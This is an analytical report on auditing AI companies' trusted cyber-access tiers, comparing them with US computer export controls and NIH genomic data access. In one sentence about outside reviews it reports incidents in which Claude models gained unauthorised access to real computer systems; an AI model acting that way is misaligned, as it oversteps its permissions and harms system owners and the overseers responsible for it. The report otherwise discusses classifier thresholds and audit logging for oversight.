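To check whether an upgrade changed a customer's access, an auditor needs to know which model handled each request. The model name in the customer's software may not show this, because it could be an alias that the company can point to different models over time. In the 20 August version of its help page, OpenAI told Blue customers to use either the "stable alias" `gpt-daybreak-blue` or the model ID `gpt-5.6-sol`, both of which led to GPT-5.6 Sol.

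The alias was stable in that customers would not have to edit their software after an upgrade. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes it as covering the company's "flagship general-purpose models", so OpenAI could later have pointed it to a successor. A log containing only the alias would not show that change.

OpenAI had not moved the alias by 5 September, two days after it released GPT-6 Astra, but it does move other aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind `chat-latest` in June, August and October.

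The Blue alias appeared under several names. On 11 August, OpenAI's changelog entry dated 7 August listed it as `daybreak-blue-latest`. By 13 November, the same entry listed it as `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`. The change is small, but it shows that an auditor needs dated copies of a company's documentation as well as the current page.

A model ID is more informative than an alias, but a model can change while its ID stays the same. On 25 September, OpenAI corrected a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and recommended that customers who used images rerun their tests, but it did not change the IDs. A complete record would therefore also include a build number or date.

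### The setting that names an access programme

By November, OpenAI had separated the model from the access programme. A customer now gives a model ID and sets `access_programs.cyber` to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. Choosing `daybreak_red` does not switch the request to a different model.

OpenAI's *WebSocket events* says that if the customer leaves the setting out, OpenAI chooses the programme based on the model and the customer's approvals. If the model belongs to the Blue tier and the customer lacks Blue access, the request may fall back to standard safeguards. The response then shows an empty value, `null`, instead of `standard`. If a project's responses used to show Blue and now show `null`, an auditor should check whether the project has lost its approval or a setting has changed.

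The setting still does not fully show which safeguards applied. OpenAI introduced an exception in late November for organisations with Red approval, so a Blue user in one of them could have sent the same request to GPT-6.1 Sol with the same setting on 21 and 30 November and met different safeguards. The record therefore also needs to include the version of the tier's rules.

### A sample record

In the hypothetical record below, one of the hospital group's exploit writers sends the same request before and after the company replaces Model A with Model B.

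| Field | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 November | 12 November |
| Request fingerprint | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| User | Seat 18 | Seat 18 |
| Grant | Hospital group, exploit work | Hospital group, exploit work |
| Tier version | Rules of 6 October | Rules of 6 October |
| Model version | Model A, build 3 | Model B, build 1 |
| Classifier version | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Score | 0.58 | 0.66 |
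| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Decision | Allowed | Blocked by classifier |
| Reviewer | None | Company analyst: legitimate request |

The same request was treated differently before and after the upgrade, even though the user, grant and tier rules stayed the same. The block was also a mistake, because the analyst judged the request legitimate.

The record also helps explain the block. If the two classifier versions use the same scale, the new score of 0.66 would have passed under the old threshold, and the old score of 0.58 would have passed under the new one, so the block required both the higher score and the lower threshold. The score may have risen because of the new classifier or because Model B wrote a more detailed answer. To find out, the company could run the old classifier on the new answer, if someone still has the text.

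The decision field should distinguish between classifier blocks, refusals by the model and fallbacks to a weaker model, because each needs a different fix. It should also show who reviewed the request. A hospital employee's approval of a colleague's request is weaker evidence than an independent analyst's, but the employee may know more about whether the hospital authorised the test.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a single pair of records could differ by chance. The company could compare many pairs by running a fixed set of 500 legitimate requests before and after the upgrade. Suppose it blocks 24 before and 36 after. If the auditor has only these totals, the evidence of a change is doubtful, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence is fairly strong if the auditor can use the fingerprints to match the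 requests and finds that 20 were blocked both times, 4 only before and 16 only after. If the upgrade had made blocks neither more nor less likely, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 16 would occur only about 1% of the time.

### Keeping the record without keeping the prompt

The 30-day limit makes stored conversations a poor basis for this comparison. Mythos 5.2 came out 34 days after Anthropic opened its new tiers. By then the company should have deleted unflagged conversations from the first few days. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for two years, but an auditor could not use those alone to calculate a block rate or find harmful requests the classifier missed.

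A company could solve part of the problem by keeping the sample record for longer than the conversation. The record would identify the request by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its text. The customer would keep the text and could supply it in a dispute, and the company could then recompute the hash to check that it matches the log. Changing one character produces a different hash, so this works for exact repeats and fixed test sets but not for similar requests. Someone could also guess a short prompt and check the guess against its hash, so the company should include a secret value when computing the hash.

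Records like these would fit with what the companies already keep. Under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but not the prompts and outputs. Its activity feed for customers' accounts goes back six years.

Customers would find the classifier version and threshold the hardest fields to fill in. When a customer disputes a block, OpenAI asks for details such as the model name, error message, request ID and time, but not the classifier version or threshold, presumably because customers do not have them. OpenAI has good reason to keep the exact threshold secret, since an attacker could use it to tune prompts. It could instead give customers a code, such as "safeguard setting 12", that changes whenever the classifier or threshold does. A team whose requests started failing would then know whether the settings had changed.

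### Three kinds of audit

A customer that audits its own staff wants to know whether each person used the model for authorised work. The customer can best judge this because it knows which systems it asked them to test. Since June, OpenAI has offered a dashboard that lists blocked requests by a label the customer attaches to each user. If a whole team shares one label, the dashboard cannot show who sent a request. It also would not reveal an intruder whose requests were all allowed, which is more likely in a tier with relaxed safeguards. To detect such an intruder, the customer also needs a log of allowed requests.

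When the AI company audits its programme, it has to compare customers. For example, it can use account records to check whether people who have left an approved team still have seats. To check whether a new classifier blocks penetration testers more often than malware analysts, it has to know which blocks were mistakes, and under zero data retention it may have to ask customers to share examples. Those who reply will probably be the ones with complaints, so the company should also ask a random sample.

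The company also has to check its own reviewers, and Anthropic's tamper-proof log helps with this. Eligible organisations can get logs that show when somebody accessed their data, so they can verify part of what the company promises about human review.

An outside auditor cannot let the company choose the evidence. If 1% of decisions broke the tier's published rules, a random sample of 300 records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. But this works only if the company has not already removed records of violations. The company could publish a hash of each day's log at the end of the day, so that any later change would be detectable. Customers could also compare a few of the company's entries with their own copies.

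### What outside checks exist

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, comes closest to requiring such an audit. For its most capable models, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and the measures taken against them, and the code lists restricting access to vetted users as a possible measure. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least ten years.

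These duties could give the AI Office a good description of a trusted-access programme, but they do not require anyone to sample individual decisions. An evaluator could find that a model is dangerous without its safeguards and never learn how often those safeguards block an approved hospital. The public may see even less, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

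California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require an independent audit. It requires a new published report only for new or substantially modified models, so a company could probably reset a classifier or narrow a tier without publishing one.

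The US government has not published its voluntary testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials test only the public version of a model or also the less restricted version that approved customers use. By contrast, US export rules for approved foreign buyers of sensitive technology require them to keep records and allow for government inspections.

Companies can also invite outside reviewers. After reporting three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic planned a review with METR, an independent evaluator. An invited reviewer may see material the company is not legally required to show, but the company decides which events the reviewer examines.

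As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published how many access grants it had made or withdrawn in each cyber tier, how often its classifiers blocked approved users, or how many of those blocks its reviewers later judged mistaken. Attackers would learn much less from these totals than from published thresholds. For a tier with only a handful of organisations, a company might have to combine several months of figures to avoid identifying a customer. For larger tiers, it could publish figures for each model release, so that members could see whether an upgrade had changed their access.

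## US export controls on computers and approved foreign buyers

US export officials faced the carry-over problem long before AI companies did. They decide which foreign buyers may have a sensitive product, and its makers then replace it with a better one. The government has handled this in two ways. In the 1990s it limited the speed of exported computers and kept raising the limits. Since 2007 it has also approved particular foreign sites to receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment, and it amends the list of goods site by site.

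### Speed limits by country

The first scheme measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a computer's design. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an early report on the scheme by Congress's auditors, explains that a higher figure means greater raw speed but doesn't show how well a machine performs a given task.

In 1994 a general licence covered computers of up to 260 MTOPS for most destinations, according to the Federal Register (1994). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) then divided countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, had no limit. Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland and South Africa. Tier 3 included China, India, Russia and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 was for countries the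 US accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, and they could get almost nothing.

The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, set its two main limits for different reasons. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, so it let Tier 3 civilians buy them without an individual licence. It set the Tier 2 limit at 10,000 MTOPS because faster machines had many strategic uses.

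Officials wanted the 1996 limits to last 18 to 24 months, but the next increase came three and a half years later. Four more followed in the next 31 months. The table gives the speed above which an exporter needed an individual licence.

| Rule took effect | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 MTOPS | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000; 6,500 from 23 January 2000 |
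| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500; 12,500 from 14 August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Merged into Tier 1, no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | No limit | 0.75 on a new scale | 0.75 on a new scale |

Over six years, the limit on computer speed for Tier 3 rose 27-fold for civilian users and 95-fold for military users. Computers for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work in Tier 3 needed an export licence at any of these speeds.

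Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland also moved up to Tier 1 in 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) ended the separate limits for military and civilian buyers in Tier 3. Officials had kept those limits separate because they believed eight-processor computers were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, but by October 2000 they no longer believed this. Three months later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) abolished Tier 2 on the grounds that its members posed no security threat.

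### One processor over the limit

By October 1999, a single processor could exceed the Tier 3 military limit of 2,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists Motorola's 400 MHz G4 at 2,469 MTOPS, 23% above that limit. A computer with one of these chips counted as a high-performance computer, although officials had designed the controls for much rarer machines.

Suppose an army office and a school in India each ordered such a computer that November. The exporter needed a licence to supply the army office. The school's computer was well under the civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS, but a 1997 defence law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country such as India. If another department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence to supply the school too. The exporter also had to report the sale after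 delivery.

Officials already knew that 2,000 MTOPS was too low. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (August 1999) stated that machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS were so widely available that the government could not control them. But the same law required the administration to wait about 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising the notification level, and the bureau delayed the increase for military buyers to match. The delay gave Congress time to examine the change, but exporters had to keep filing paperwork for single-processor computers until 23 January 2000.

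The new limits were also close to the speeds of machines about to go on sale. Intel expected to have a chip by July 2000 that would give 6,250 MTOPS in a four-processor computer and 12,251 in an eight-processor one. The limits were 6,500 and 12,300, so the eight-processor computer would be only 0.4% under the limit, and a slightly faster chip would put it over. In March 2000, before the chip was due, officials raised the civilian limit to 20,000.

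An AI company would have a similar problem if it restricted models above a fixed benchmark score to a trusted-access tier. A limit set at Mythos 5.1's security score, for example, would have restricted Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's ordinary line, even if attackers could already get an equally capable model elsewhere.

### Whether the increases were justified

The 1997 law required the president to report to Congress before raising the limit. The report had to cover how easily buyers could get such computers from other countries, how the computers could be used militarily, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate. In 1999, for example, the administration covered the first two subjects but replaced the third with a discussion of why the US computer industry mattered.

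The increase to 190,000 MTOPS relied on a forecast that proved wrong. The administration predicted that ten companies would be selling 32-processor servers of roughly this speed by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making them and that several had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted a higher limit, and Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply.

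Defense Department officials told GAO that the new level was based on the market and the government's ability to enforce a limit, not on the machines' military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the department's own military computing needs. There was also little commercial urgency, since Commerce received only 16 applications in 2001 to export machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15 of them.

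The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but still thought the higher limit was right, because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had found the same weakness two years earlier. It called the whole system ineffective because people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts when the limit was 28,000.

But running a cluster is harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not provide the same abilities as a single powerful machine. The old limit could therefore still slow a military laboratory that had a cluster. The administration was probably right that the limit of 85,000 would not last, but it had little evidence for more than doubling it at that time.

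An AI company that plans to open older models once attackers can download an equivalent should likewise not rely on a forecast of when that will happen, especially one from people who want wider access.

The US also moved ahead of its partners. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in mid-2002. An American company could sell China a machine nearly seven times as fast as that without a licence. The other members agreed to 190,000 that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). (The bureau had changed its name in 2002.)

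### A new measure in 2006

Raising the limit didn't solve the problems with MTOPS itself. The formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly to handle multimedia. Counting them could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also didn't distinguish collections of cheap processors from vector supercomputers, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once and had more military value.

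The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure called adjusted peak performance. This counts only high-precision calculations on decimal numbers, in trillions per second, and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

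A computer with ordinary processors that performs 2 trillion such calculations per second scores 0.6, below the new limit of 0.75, so a civilian buyer in China could receive it without a licence. A vector machine of the same speed scores 1.8 and needs a licence. Under MTOPS, officials could not have exempted the first machine without also loosening control of the second.

After choosing a better measure, officials still had to set the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that they could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over the other levels considered. Since the previous increase in the limit, Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions on their use. Under the new limit, 28 of them would need no licence and carry no conditions.

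GAO also criticised the administration for relying on a public ranking of the 500 fastest computers, whose figures come from the machines' owners and makers. Commerce replied that the organisers require test results and check some at random. The Defense Department said its own tests of comparable machines had given consistent results, but neither department documented how many machines it had compared. The ranking was probably a reasonable guide to which computers existed, though it gave no information about how a foreign military would use them.

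Officials had to convert many smaller limits to the new scale. Where the international agreement gave no figure, they found a chip at the old limit, calculated its new score and rounded up. One limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip, became 0.00001 on the new scale. They also found a procedural rule that still referred to 500 MTOPS because they had repeatedly overlooked it when raising the main limit. OpenAI's guide for Daybreak administrators had likewise not been updated.

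### Approving a site instead of each shipment

Under the Validated End-User programme, which Commerce created in June 2007, an approved company can receive listed goods at a named site without its suppliers needing a licence for each delivery. This can save a great deal of paperwork for a chip plant, which needs a steady supply of machines, parts and software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the procedure in *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the part of the export regulations that covers licence applications. An applicant describes its business and ownership, and lists the goods it wants, their intended use and the sites that will receive them. It also explains how it will keep records and agrees to on-site reviews by US officials. Reviews can continue after approval, and officials may ask to inspect the records.

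A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides whether to approve a company, with other agencies joining where appropriate. If the committee approves, Commerce adds the company to a public list showing the approved sites, the goods each may receive and the approval date. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limited the goods to civilian use at the company's own facility. An approval can't include goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

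When an approved company wants a new kind of product, the committee can add it to that company's list. This is quicker than checking a new company, because the approved company has already provided evidence about its site and records. But the committee must vote unanimously to add a product, as it must to approve a company. It can remove a product by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation checked in August 2026.

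The voting rule makes it easier to lose access than to gain it. Suppose each of the four departments has a 90% chance of supporting a new product, independently of the others. All four would agree about 66% of the time, and at least three about 95% of the time. In practice the departments would discuss their objections, so the real difference may be smaller. A unanimous vote is still a sensible precaution for goods the government can't easily get back.

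The programme now covers data centres as well as other sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, last updated in November 2024, ties each data-centre approval to specific buildings. Operators may move equipment within the same country only to other approved locations of their own.

### The Chinese plants of Samsung and SK hynix

In 2023 the US gave several foreign chipmakers in China much broader approvals, which let them receive most American goods, software and technology for making chips without individual licences. Because the approvals covered so much, a plant could often buy a newer machine without asking the committee for an amendment. Anthropic's promise that its cyber tiers would cover future models had a similar effect.

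On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would revoke the validated end-user authorizations of three chip plants in China. Its notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), covers Samsung's plant, SK hynix's plant and a plant in Dalian still listed under Intel's name. SK hynix had acquired the Dalian plant earlier that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The law firm also mentions Taiwanese owners among those affected, but the notice covers only these three plants.

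The companies had 120 days from publication on 2 September to apply for ordinary licences. The bureau held no public consultation, which the law did not require. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. Filling in the forms would take 495 hours in total, at half an hour each, but a plant could lose much more time waiting for a decision.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the programme a "loophole" and argued that it had given the companies an advantage over their competitors, since no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. This is a reasonable argument for equal treatment, but it doesn't suggest that the three plants had become less trustworthy, and in the notice the bureau did not accuse any of them of breaking the rules. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the US had acted out of "selfishness".

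The bureau intended to grant licences that would let the existing plants keep operating but not add capacity or upgrade their technology, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China*. OpenAI similarly let existing customers keep GPT-5.5-Cyber but did not make it available to new ones. Such a rule protects work already under way, but a plant that can't upgrade will gradually fall behind its competitors.

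At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that the US had granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants during 2026. With these licences, the companies did not have to seek permission for every delivery, but unlike the old approvals, the licences had a fixed end date. Global Trade Alert's *BIS removes Intel, Samsung, and SK Hynix* listed no date for a reversal of the removals in the copy stored in August 2026. Unless policy changes, the two companies will need new permission for 2027.

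An annual licence lets officials respond to new tools without ending a plant's access abruptly. It also lets them impose new terms each year, which makes it risky to invest in a plant that will take years to pay for itself. An AI company could use annual renewals too, but models change several times a year, so it would still need a rule for releases between renewals.

### Changing the limit or changing the list

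Under the first scheme, the US government raised the limit for a whole group of countries as computers became faster. Every eligible buyer in Tier 3 benefited on the same day, including buyers the government knew nothing about. This took little work per buyer, but a limit that suited a university could be too loose for a weapons laboratory. Officials tried to correct for this with the extra rules for military buyers and weapons programmes, but those rules depended on exporters knowing who their customers were.

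The second scheme changed the list for one site at a time. Officials could approve different goods for a memory-chip plant than for a plant that made something else, and they could refuse a particular machine without ending the plant's whole approval. But each amendment took up four departments' time. If 50 sites each asked for two additions a year, the committee would have to decide 100 requests, and a single department could block any of them. The broad approvals of 2023 removed much of this work, but they also removed much of the officials' control.

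OpenAI's rules for Blue and Red resemble the computer limits because one change affects everyone in a tier. Anthropic's proposed exemptions for individual biology projects are closer to the site lists. A company with thousands of approved users could hardly review each of them at every release, but it could use a general rule for routine work and individually review only the few users who need the most dangerous abilities.

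### Shipped machines and hosted models

The US government can't switch off a computer once it has left the country, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours of a government order. This is the most important difference between exporting computers and granting access to models, and it affects how much officials or companies need to know before they approve someone.

A computer's export licence often specified where the buyer had to keep it and what it could be used for. US officials were supposed to check compliance in person, but in China the government scheduled the visits, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. By contrast, an AI company can watch for misuse on its own servers, unless the customer's data arrangements prevent it, and can suspend an account the same day.

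A company can therefore reasonably approve some users of a hosted model on less evidence than an export official would need. But withdrawing access doesn't undo harm already done. If an intruder has used the model to write an exploit, they will still have the exploit after the company closes their account.

Approved users also can't rely on access as much when it can be withdrawn quickly. The machines inside Samsung's plant still worked after 31 December 2025, although the plant needed licences for some new parts and supplies. A customer who loses a hosted model keeps its earlier answers but can no longer use it. The plants also had 120 days' notice, while Anthropic's customers had none.

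A shipped computer also stays the same unless somebody upgrades it, and the export rules covered upgrades. From late March 2001, a Tier 3 buyer with an 80,000-MTOPS computer could not use the licence exemption to buy parts that would bring it to 100,000, because the limit of 85,000 applied to the upgraded computer, even if officials had no objection to the parts themselves. A hosted model can be upgraded without any shipment for officials to check.

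In 2001, exporters' reports on certain shipments had to include the model number, serial number and speed of each computer. Those details would still be accurate a year later unless someone had upgraded the machine, so exporters' records could be simpler than those needed to audit a hosted model.

Export officials had already considered remote use by then. A buyer who relied on the exemption could not let nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria use the computer "either physically or computationally", with a partial exception for some commercial users. The rule depended on the computer's owner to keep them out, whereas an AI company that hosts its model can refuse them itself if it can establish who they are.

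Open-weight models fit the export comparison much better. Once someone has downloaded one, its developer can't withdraw it, add a classifier or see how it is used. The developer therefore has to judge the danger before release, as officials did with computers.

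## Access to human genomic data at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also gives out data that it can't fully take back. Approved scientists download genetic and health data about research participants from its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Each approval covers one project at one institution for one year. NIH has tightened and later loosened an access tier as its view of the risk changed, and in 2025 it imposed new conditions on people it had already approved.

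### A project, a signature and a year

In its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, NIH (2014) divided the data into an open tier, which anyone may use, and a controlled tier. The controlled tier holds records of individual people, without their names. The tier depends on what participants agreed to when they joined a study. In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), GAO counted 28 NIH repositories with individual-level data, 21 of which restricted access.

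To get controlled data, a researcher describes the project in one or two paragraphs. The researcher must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor, so students and postdoctoral fellows can use the data only under someone else's approval. An official who can legally bind the institution also signs the request. A data access committee of federal employees then checks that the project fits the participants' consent, which may allow any health research or only research on one disease. NIH posts the researcher's name, institution and project online.

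After a year, the researcher must renew the approval or close out the project. Closing out means destroying all the data except an encrypted copy of the minimum needed to support published results. The researcher can't use that copy to answer new questions.

The table gives the rules for changes during the year. Most of them come from the *Data Use Certification Agreement* that NIH has used since 25 January 2025.

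| What changes | What the researcher must do |
|---|---|
| NIH releases a new version of the dataset | Nothing, unless NIH indicates otherwise; the same terms cover all versions |
| The project needs another dataset | Amend the request |
| The researcher wants to use the data for something outside the request | Submit a new request |
| The researcher moves to another institution | Close out before leaving, then submit a new request signed by the new institution |
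| The researcher leaves but the project stays | Transfer it to another qualified researcher at the same institution |

A new version of a dataset is the closest match to a new AI model, and NIH's rule for new versions is lenient. NIH can be lenient because a new version usually adds or removes information from the same study, and the approved project still limits what the researcher may do with it.

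An older version of a dataset can cause more trouble than its replacement, whereas with AI models the newer version usually raises the risk. In one case, a dataset included data from a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users had already downloaded it. NIH asked them all to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, then posted a corrected version.

NIH also requires researchers to cite the exact version of the dataset when they publish. Readers can therefore tell which data produced a result.

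### How Homer and colleagues found people in pooled data

NIH originally kept pooled statistics in the open tier. A typical entry might show how common a genetic variant was among several hundred people with diabetes. These figures seemed safe to publish because they included no names and were averaged over so many people.

In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) described a forensic method for telling whether one person's DNA is present in a sample mixed from many people. It could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. They pointed out that it also worked on the variant frequencies published by genetic studies, so pooling the data did "not mask identity".

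The method compares a person's DNA with two sets of frequencies, one from the study group and one from a reference population. At each position in the genome, the person has zero, one or two copies of a variant, which gives a personal frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. The comparison is

*D* = |person − reference| − |person − study group|

A positive *D* means the person is closer to the study group than to the reference population. Here is an invented example with four positions.

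| Position | Person | Reference | Study group | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 − 0.37 = +0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 − 0.28 = +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 − 0.11 = −0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 − 0.78 = +0.02 |

The average is +0.015, which suggests that the person was in the study. But four positions are too few to prove it, because a group of 500 people would often differ from the reference by this much by chance.

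The method becomes powerful when it uses many positions. Each member of a group of 500 pulls the group's frequencies towards their own by one five-hundredth of the distance between them. If that distance averages 0.3, the pull is 0.0006 at each position, while chance typically moves a frequency by about 0.015. Over *s* independent positions, the chance differences largely cancel out and the pull does not, so the strength of the evidence is roughly

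0.0006 × √*s* / 0.015

This comes to 0.4 with 100 positions, which is indistinguishable from chance, and to 4 with 10,000, which someone outside the study would reach about once in 30,000 tests. The chips geneticists used in 2008 measured hundreds of thousands of positions, although neighbouring positions are not fully independent. The test can also give misleading results if the reference population has a different ancestry from the study group.

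An attacker would first need the target's genetic data, for example from a DNA sample. The attacker would then learn that the target belonged to the study group. If everyone in the group had diabetes, this would reveal the target's diagnosis.

### Ten years from removal to reopening

NIH responded in August 2008 by moving the pooled statistics to the controlled tier. Scientists who had been able to look up a variant's frequency online now had to apply for access. The data had not changed since NIH first judged them safe to publish, but outsiders had learned to do more with them. An old AI model can likewise become more dangerous as people learn to do more with it.

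The removal could not affect copies that people had already downloaded, so it protected participants in later studies much better than those whose statistics had been public for months.

In September 2017, NIH proposed making most of these statistics available again through a "public, rapid-access model", according to NHGRI's *NIH seeks comment on proposal to update data management* (2017). Three university associations disagreed, telling NIH that researchers should get summary results through "appropriate controlled access", according to AAU's *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing*.

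On 1 November 2018, NIH allowed unrestricted access to the statistics from most studies. It explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) that open access could greatly benefit research and clinical care, with low risk to participants' privacy. It kept controls for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits.

NIH had weighed the likelihood and potential harm of an attack against the value of the statistics to researchers, though nobody had refuted Homer and colleagues' mathematics. Weighing risk against value is a reasonable way to decide, but NIH seems to have relied more on consultation than on measured attacks.

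NIH asked the institutions that had submitted the data to identify the sensitive studies. According to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018), this applied to studies already in the database as well as new ones. This was sensible because the institutions knew their participants better than NIH did, and it let NIH reopen most of the tier without treating every study alike.

NIH imposed the restriction the month the paper appeared, but took ten years to lift it. NIH was right to act quickly, because published data can't be recalled. But a temporary restriction with a fixed review date, perhaps two years later, would have protected participants just as well at first and might have given researchers their statistics back much sooner. An AI company that tightens a tier after a newly discovered jailbreak could also set a review date.

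### New conditions for approved researchers

In July 2024, NIH announced a stricter security standard for anyone using controlled data, to take effect on 25 January 2025. Researchers must attest that their institution's computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard with 110 controls for protecting sensitive information outside federal systems. The requirement applies even if NIH does not fund the research.

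Existing users came under the standard when they renewed their agreements, according to *ATTENTION*, a University of Michigan notice to its researchers. Because every approval lasts one year, the standard would reach all continuing projects by late January 2026. Yearly renewal therefore let NIH phase in the change without setting a separate deadline for existing users.

Universities still found the timetable difficult. COGR, an association of research universities, called the costs "substantial" in its *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), especially for institutions with no compliant system to build on. COGR asked for more time. NIH refused but agreed to accept institutions that had made their best effort and written a plan to close the remaining gaps.

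This compromise kept research going, but it means an attestation does not show that an institution has all 110 controls in place. An institution could still face compliance action for misleading statements, according to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025).

Some researchers lost access anyway. In October 2025, nine months after the standard took effect, Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) announced a temporary pause in access to dbGaP and similar data while the institution worked on its systems. The researchers had done nothing wrong and could not fix the problem themselves. A security team could lose access in the same way if its employer is slow to meet an AI company's new sign-in rules.

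### The bar on institutions in six countries

In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject new access requests from countries of concern. It continued to renew earlier approvals where appropriate, so researchers already using the data could finish their work.

A year later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), released on 2 April, went further by prohibiting institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using the agency's controlled-access repositories "and associated data", starting 4 April. The notice contains no exception for existing approvals, so institutions with those approvals appear to have had two days' warning. It does not specify whether they had to destroy data they had already downloaded.

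Researchers in the countries affected by the change, nearly all of them in China, made about 7% of the roughly 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 3,300, according to GAO. NIH's committees approved around 78% of these, much the same rate as for requests from elsewhere.

NIH gave several reasons for rejecting new requests in 2024. A few requests had raised doubts about who was applying, reviews took a lot of staff time, and NIH expected later security rules to end some of these users' access anyway. US intelligence agencies had also warned that foreign governments could use Americans' genetic data for surveillance or coercion.

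The record of violations gives little support for the bar on access from countries of concern, but it isn't good evidence against the bar either. None of the 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 involved a country of concern. But NIH found violations through whistleblowers, researchers' own reports, and the forms researchers submit at renewal or close-out. A government that wanted to misuse the data would be very unlikely to disclose this in a report or on a form.

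The bar was at least easier to apply than the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, because it depends on an institution's location, which NIH's committees already knew from the application, rather than on each user's nationality.

Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported that it was less clear what American scientists could still share with colleagues in the six countries. They could probably share very little controlled data, because NIH's agreement already barred researchers from passing it to anyone the agency had not approved, and the agency would no longer approve institutions in those countries.

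### Rules for repositories and a wider controlled tier

The January 2025 update had also set a security standard for the repositories themselves. In September 2025, NIH's *Required Security and Operational Standards* (2025) added further requirements, including some for access procedures, identity checks and logs, to be phased in by 25 February 2026. A repository that can't comply may move its data to one that can, or disable access until it meets the standards, according to NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025). A researcher with a valid approval and a secure computer could therefore still lose access because the repository doesn't meet the standards.

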